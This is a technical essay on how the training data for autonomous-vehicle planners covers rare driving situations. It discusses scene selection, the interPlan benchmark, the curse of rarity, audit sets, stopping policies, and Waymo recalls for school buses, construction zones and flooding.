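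MOSAIC beat random selection when both added the same number of clips, and it matched or exceeded simpler methods' results with up to 82% fewer added clips. It reached the performance of the full dataset with 42% fewer. These figures exclude the computing for the trial runs. The benchmark was NAVSIM, which scores planned trajectories, so the savings may not carry over to full closed-loop driving. The method also assumes that the gains from different groups add up, which is false if the planner learns the same thing from two cities.

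Random scenes are the better choice for a team that has only a few hundred scenes, because almost any new scene adds something at that stage, and choosing carefully would require knowing what the planner lacks. Random scenes also make sense when they take few resources to collect, or when the team does not trust its rule for scoring scenes, since scoring only picks out the kinds of difficulty that the rule measures.

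Once adding random scenes brings diminishing returns, selecting scenes deliberately becomes more attractive. Suppose one scene in 50 contains a difficult merge and a team already has 10,000 random scenes, 200 of them with merges. Another 40,000 random scenes would add 800 merges but leave their share of the training set at 2%. Adding only the 800 merge scenes would raise that share to 9%, with a training set of just 10,800 scenes. The team would still have to find the merges, so this works best with a large stock of unused recordings or a generator that can produce merges on request. Jeon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones.

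The fairest comparisons hold the total budget fixed, but most studies fix only part of it. Cornelisse and colleagues fixed the number of simulator steps but drew all their scenes at random, so their results show the value of variety, not of selection. Bronstein and colleagues compared equal numbers of clips without counting the work of scoring them. MOSAIC's comparison leaves out the trial runs, and CL4AD's savings leave out the runs needed to tune the method. The CounterPlay experiments come closest to counting everything, because their budget includes rejected attempts, and choosing scenes by learnability barely helped there. Selecting scenes can therefore be a poor use of the budget for a planner that has already had a lot of training.

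## Rare interactions that the training sample misses

Any finite training set leaves out some types of encounter, whether engineers pick the scenes at random or deliberately. If a type makes up a share p of encounters in use, the probability that it is absent from n independent random samples is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A training sample of 2,000 encounters has a 13.5% chance of missing an interaction type that occurs once in 1,000 encounters, and an 82% chance of missing one that occurs once in 10,000. For a 95% chance of including a type at least once, engineers need about 3/p samples, where p is the type's frequency. That is 3,000 samples for the more common type and 30,000 for the rarer one. A planner usually needs more than one example to learn from, so in practice engineers need more samples than this.

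The formula also assumes the samples are independent. If 2,000 clips come from 50 drives, and a hazard appears only on snowy days, the number of drives matters more than the number of clips.

A single rare type of interaction may not matter much, but there are many such types. Suppose 100 types each occur once in 10,000 encounters and together make up 1% of traffic. A random training sample of 2,000 encounters will miss about 82 of these types. About one in 120 encounters in use will then be of a type the planner never trained on.

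### Estimating the share of unseen types

Engineers don't know how many rare types exist, but they can estimate how often the missing ones occur. The method is *Good–Turing estimation*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It needs only the number of types that appear exactly once in the sample, N₁:

share of encounters in use that belong to unseen types ≈ N₁ / n

In the example with 100 rare types, about 16 will appear exactly once in 2,000 samples. The estimated share of interactions whose type the sample misses is therefore 16/2,000 = 0.8%, and the true share is 0.82%.

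The estimate works because a type that appears once could easily have been missed. A type with frequency p adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected unseen share and p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected value of N₁/n. These two terms are almost equal for each rare type, so the estimate doesn't require knowing the frequencies.

By chance, N₁ could easily be 12 or 20 instead of 16, which would give an estimate of 0.6% or 1.0%. The result also depends on how finely the engineers define a type. If every left turn counts as one type, few types will appear only once and coverage will look excellent. If each combination of speeds and distances is its own type, nearly every scene will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. The estimate also measures only how often unseen types occur, not how dangerous they are.

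Good–Turing estimation requires samples drawn in the same way as encounters occur in use, so it can't measure how well a strategically chosen training set covers those encounters. Suppose an engineer simulates 250 samples of each of eight known types of encounter. No type appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although all 100 rare types are missing. If the engineer then adds one staged example of each rare type to these 2,000 scenes, the estimate rises to about 5%, although none of the types is missing any more.

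### How strategic sampling creates gaps

A random sample can miss a rare type of interaction by chance, and a larger sample makes this less likely. But if the sampling rule gives a type of interaction zero probability, no number of samples will include it, and importance weighting can't correct for its absence.

Some gaps in the training sample come from a wrong estimate, such as an interaction region based on too low a closing speed. Others develop during training. A scene that the planner has never solved has a learnability of zero, so a rule that favours learnable scenes may stop using it.

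The hardest gaps to find are situations missing from the engineers' initial list. Kim and colleagues sorted pairs of routes at an intersection into eight types of encounter. Their list is sensible for two cars that follow their lanes, but it has no entry for a car that reverses out of the intersection or a police officer who waves one driver through a red light. Checking the eight types, however thoroughly, would not reveal that these cases are missing.

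### interPlan

The interPlan benchmark measures how planners trained on ordinary driving cope with situations that are rare or absent in their data. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, built it by editing recorded nuPlan scenes. There are 80 scenes, ten for each of eight types:

- a construction zone that blocks the lane
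- crashed vehicles in the road
- pedestrians who cross unlawfully, for example at a bus stop
- a parked vehicle that the car can squeeze past
- a parked vehicle that the car can pass only by using the oncoming lane
- lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic.

The pedestrians start to cross when the ego vehicle approaches, so the planner always has a chance to react. In the lane-change scenes, some other cars follow ordinary IDM and brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, while more assertive ones react only once it has merged completely. The score is nuPlan's, except that a planner also earns credit for completing the lane changes on its route and scores zero if it gets stuck behind an obstacle.

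Hallgarten and colleagues first looked for hard scenes by searching nuPlan's standard test set for those where the rule-based planner PDM scored below 60%. They found 51. In 20 of these, the simulation was at fault, for instance because the ego vehicle started off the road or an object suddenly appeared in front of it. In another eight, the IDM cars did something unrealistic, such as running a red light. Thirteen showed basic planner errors, six were collisions with pedestrians who could not react, and four were collisions at merges where the IDM cars ignored the ego vehicle. None was an interactive lane change, so the researchers had to construct such scenes themselves.

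The table shows results for two learned planners and two rule-based ones. DTPP generates many trajectories and uses a learned cost to choose among them.

| | GameFormer (learned) | DTPP (learned) | IDM (rules) | PDM (rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nuPlan scenes | 75 | 73 | 77 | 92 |
| interPlan, overall | 11 | 25 | 31 | 42 |
| Construction zone | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Crashed vehicles | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
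| Pedestrians | 48 | 44 | 66 | 48 |
| Squeezing past a parked vehicle | 0 | 10 | 0 | 74 |
| Using the oncoming lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Lane changes, average of three densities | 14 | 37 | 61 | 62 |
| Lane-change scenes in which it reached the goal lane | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Distelzweig and colleagues later measured similar drops. The learned Diffusion Planner's score fell from 82.80 on ordinary scenes to 25.76 on interPlan, and PDM's fell from 92.13 to 41.68. Their self-play planner's score fell much less, from 67.24 to 42.10, about the same as PDM's on interPlan.

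Distribution shift explains only part of these drops. PDM also fails, and it follows fixed rules, so it has no training scenes that could lack construction zones. It fails because it cannot change lanes or drive around a blocked lane. Its overall score overstates how well it drives, because it earns 62 points in the lane-change scenes for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. It averages 30 on the other five types.

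The evidence for distribution shift is stronger for the learned planners. Hallgarten and colleagues found the lowest scores among planners that output a path directly. These planners often left the road or crashed during lane changes, and one stopped and got stuck. Planners that choose among physically feasible trajectories did better. But neither study trained the same planner with and without the missing types of interaction, which a fair measurement would require.

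The benchmark is so small that each scene is worth 1.25 points of the overall score, and one lucky or unlucky run can change the order of two planners. Distelzweig and colleagues also criticise it for using few maps and only IDM-type traffic. Its creators had to think of every scene, so it tests hazards that are rare in nuPlan but familiar to engineers. Engineers can add these hazards to training, as the *TerraZero* team did.

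### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that rare events are hard to learn from even when the data contains them. Training adjusts a network by averaging the changes computed from individual scenes. If nearly all scenes are uneventful, random variation in their changes can obscure the contribution of the few that matter.

Suppose every scene pushes one of the network's parameters up or down by one unit. Ordinary scenes push it in either direction equally often, so they cancel out on average. Dangerous scenes, one in 10,000, always push it up, so the average push is 0.0001 units. The random variation in an average over n scenes is about 1/√n, so the useful signal is as large as the noise only after 100 million scenes. If a program could set the push from every ordinary scene to zero, 10,000 scenes would be enough.

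Liu and Feng prove the general version. If ordinary scenes contribute nothing on average, removing them leaves the expected update unchanged and can only reduce its variance. If pushes are also equally strong in ordinary and dangerous scenes, the variance falls by a factor of at least 1/p, or 10,000 in the example. This factor is inversely proportional to the frequency of dangerous scenes. Liu and Feng describe the variance of ordinary training as growing exponentially with rarity because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. In the example, training gets harder as dangerous scenes become rarer because the signal shrinks while the noise stays the same.

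As a planner gets safer, it encounters fewer dangerous situations, so its own driving supplies less of the data still needed to train it.

Removing the ordinary scenes can't add information about dangerous events that the sample doesn't contain. A random set of 10,000 scenes contains one dangerous scene on average, but 37% of such sets contain none. The program also has to recognise which scenes matter. In an earlier version of the argument, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng warn against keeping only crashes, because the planner also needs scenes in which it narrowly avoided one. Much of a recording that ends in a crash is also uneventful. Ordinary scenes are useful too. Bronstein and colleagues found that a planner trained only on the hardest clips drove badly in easy ones.

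Liu and Feng propose three kinds of remedy: collecting or generating more rare events, building models that reason better from little data, and preventing dangerous situations from arising. Most later work takes the first approach. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that dangerous interactions make up less than 0.03% of driving time, or about one second per hour. It cites a test in which cut-ins and similar manoeuvres raised collision rates by up to 26 times. Its own method trains a simplified copy of the planner, searches for scenes in which the copy fails, and trains the original planner on them.

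*RCG* (2025) uses records of real accidents to make simulated attacks more realistic. Training against these attacks raised success rates by an average of 9.2%. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) begins with the moment of impact and runs the vehicles' movements backwards to find a starting state. This avoids adding a hand-designed attacker to normal traffic. Planners trained on the resulting scenes drove more safely.

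These methods make known kinds of danger more common in training, so they address the problem of weak signals. They help less with dangers that no accident record or attack model includes. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), which inserts hazards into real driving scenes, suggests that planners still handle even known kinds of danger poorly. In its 21 tasks, existing planners frequently failed to keep enough distance from the hazard.

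Hallgarten and colleagues tried an early form of the second remedy. A language model chose a manoeuvre, such as overtaking or waiting, and PDM carried it out. With Llama-7B, this raised the interPlan score from 42 to 53. The larger Llama-13B raised it only to 48, and GPT-3.5 lowered it to 40. The language models often switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting. These models are several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to what current models could do.

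### Rare situations in driverless services

Waymo's driverless taxis give some idea of how rare situations cause trouble on real roads. On 17 October 2025, after media reports, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Waymo vehicles that passed stopped school buses. NHTSA estimated in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the problem affected 2,000 vehicles. Tanya Topka, head of the agency's defects office, later asked Waymo about a letter that listed 19 incidents in Austin, Texas.

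Waymo gave its explanation in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The vehicles stopped or began to stop for the bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo had designed them not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a vehicle as blocking the bus, and the vehicle moved off. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

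Waymo attributes the incident to a conflict between two rules of behaviour, triggered by a change in prediction, and does not mention missing training data. The incident therefore shows that a software update can create a new failure in a type of interaction that the designers knew about, but it isn't evidence that the planner had never encountered a school bus.

Construction zones are another known type of rare scenario, and one of the eight types in interPlan. Between 11 April and 18 May 2026, 13 Waymo vehicles entered closed sections of freeway. Six failed to recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix, and seven drove between the cones marking a closed lane near San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the vehicles prioritising the avoidance of other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo updated the software in June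 and resumed freeway driving.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

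The other recall filed that day concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a vehicle obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. An engineer could list "officer directing traffic" as a scenario and still not think of that variation.

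On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but still drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo's interim remedy, which was to keep its vehicles away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This is the third of Liu and Feng's remedies, since it avoids the dangerous situation instead of training for it.

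The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 shows why the assumption of independent encounters matters. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) describes vehicles that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

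A dark traffic signal is rare, but a single car can respond to it reasonably. The difficulty came from thousands of dark signals at once. A commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School adds that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each vehicle separately. A training set of individual intersections would not contain this problem even if it included many dark signals.

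In other cases the cause is still undetermined. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

None of these documents describes the planner's training data, so they can't show how many of the failures came from gaps in training. They also don't show that the vehicles are unsafe overall. Rivers cites Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A fleet can have a low crash rate and still fail repeatedly in one rare type of encounter, because rare encounters have little effect on the average.

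### Reserving some uniform samples

The simplest safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the training scenes uniformly from real traffic. If this share is ε and the remaining scenes follow a strategic rule s, the training distribution is

q(x) = (1 − ε) × s(x) + ε × p(x)

Every scene that occurs in use can then be selected, and no importance weight p(x)/q(x) can exceed 1/ε. With ε = 20%, the largest possible weight is 5.

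A reserve of this size will probably include the more common types of interaction that the strategic rule excludes, but it can easily miss rare ones. In a training set of 2,000 scenes, 400 are sampled uniformly for the reserve. If the rule excludes a type that makes up 1% of traffic, the reserve has a 2% chance of missing it. For a type that occurs once in 1,000 encounters, the chance is 67%, compared with 13.5% if all 2,000 scenes were sampled uniformly. The reserve is still worth having, because it uses only a fifth of the scenes and doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what matters.

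### Separate audit sets

An audit set is a random sample of real encounters that the engineers keep out of training. They check whether each audit scene belongs to a type missing from the training set. If 20 out of 5,000 do, the planner will meet a type it has not trained on in about 0.4% of real encounters. Unlike Good–Turing estimation on the training set, this method works however the training scenes were chosen, because only the audit set has to match real traffic.

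If the engineers find no missing types in 5,000 scenes, they can be 95% confident that the missing share is below 3/5,000, or 0.06%. If each of Waymo's 4,488 vehicles has 200 encounters a day, or about 900,000 in total, a share of 0.06% would still be about 540 encounters a day.

Engineers also need a fresh audit sample after they add the missing types to the training set, because the old audit scenes will then show perfect coverage. They need another when the service moves to a new city or starts to use freeways. Somebody also has to notice when a scene is of a new type, which is difficult to automate because a program that sorts scenes into known types may put an unfamiliar one in the nearest category.

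### Learning from failures in the fleet

A large fleet quickly encounters rare types of interaction. In 900,000 encounters a day, a type that occurs once in 10,000 comes up about 90 times, although a training set of 2,000 scenes would probably lack it. A type that occurs once in a million comes up almost daily.

Waymo's school-bus filing shows that correcting a failure found through field monitoring can take about eight weeks. Monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September 2025, engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the corrected software reached the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Because this method exposes the public to rare situations before engineers know about them, it is more acceptable for failures that lead to a citation than for fatal ones.

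Mining also finds only failures that leave a trace, such as a crash or a citation, and may miss a car that passes too close to a cyclist. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's *shadow mode*, which compares what a human driver does with what the automated system would have done, so it can flag a disagreement without an accident. They note that the literature gives no details of how it works. Engineers also have to sort through the scenes they find. More than half of the low-scoring scenes that Hallgarten and colleagues collected were due to faults in the simulation or its traffic, though a fleet's real recordings would not have those faults.

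Fixing the recorded failures may not prevent others of the same type. The autumn freeway incidents came after Waymo had changed its software in response to the spring ones. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is also examining whether the school-bus update failed, since most of the violations occurred after Waymo deployed it.

### Planners that stop or ask for help

A planner could also detect that its training doesn't cover the current situation, and stop. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) presents SeqRejectron, a method for imitation learning that has mathematical guarantees. It needs recordings of an expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only the expert's states in the environment where the planner will operate. For driving, dashcam videos could provide these state-only recordings.

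The basic version of the method first finds all the candidate policies that agree with every recorded action. It picks one to drive and a few others as *validators*. The planner continues as long as all the validators would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement.

In the left-turn example, suppose the oncoming car was at least 100 metres away in every recorded turn. One policy that fits these recordings always turns, and another turns only if the car is more than 60 metres away. When a car appears at 50 metres, the two policies disagree, so the planner stops before entering the oncoming lane. If every validator were a policy that always turns, the planner would turn. The method therefore uses the recordings from the new environment to choose validators that are likely to disagree in time.

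Goel and colleagues prove that the planner will rarely stop in its training environment and that, in the new one, it will do nearly as well as the expert until it stops. The amount of data needed doesn't grow with episode length if the total cost of an episode has a fixed limit, but it can be very large. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 8.4 million recorded runs from each environment to limit both the stopping rate and the relative extra cost to 5%. The method may do far better in practice than this worst case, but a neural network can represent vastly more than a million policies.

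The guarantee also applies only to the average cost over the new environment. A type of interaction that occurs once in 10,000 runs could incur the maximum cost every time and still add only 0.01% of that maximum to the average, well within the allowance of 5%. If the unlabelled recordings also lack this type, the method has no data for choosing validators for it.

The mathematics counts penalties only until the planner stops, so stopping itself carries no penalty. But a car that stops in an intersection blocks other drivers, and stopping on a freeway may cause the collision it was meant to prevent. A usable system needs a safe place to stop and must detect the problem early enough to get there.

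Asking a person for help also has limits. According to the preliminary account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the vehicle drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The Waymo vehicle had stopped correctly, and the handover caused its error.

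The power cut shows what can happen when many vehicles request help at once. If 50 remote workers each took 30 seconds per request, they could answer 100 a minute. If 300 requests arrived every minute, 2,000 would be waiting after ten minutes, and a new one would take 20 minutes to reach a worker. After the power cut, Waymo decided to give its vehicles more information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. That reduces the number of requests, but it also means that remote workers check fewer of the crossings.

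The threshold for stopping is therefore a compromise. *Vehicle-Conditional Split-Conformal Calibration for Risk-Budgeted Sub-Second Proxy-Triggered Vehicle Instability Warnings* uses held-out data to set how often a monitor for unfamiliar inputs raises a false alarm. Setting this rate would help a company decide how many remote workers it needs, but it doesn't limit how many real dangers the monitor misses. Engineers can measure those misses only on examples of the dangers.

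### Requirements for unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when no part has broken but the system's design or abilities are inadequate for the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. A list of tested scenarios is evidence only for the known ones, so developers also need something like a random audit set or a long record of driving in the conditions of use.

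UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars with a driver on board, requires the system to prompt the driver to take over when it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must perform a manoeuvre that minimises the risk, normally by stopping. This works only if the system detects the event, and the vehicles in Phoenix drove past the closure signs without recognising them.
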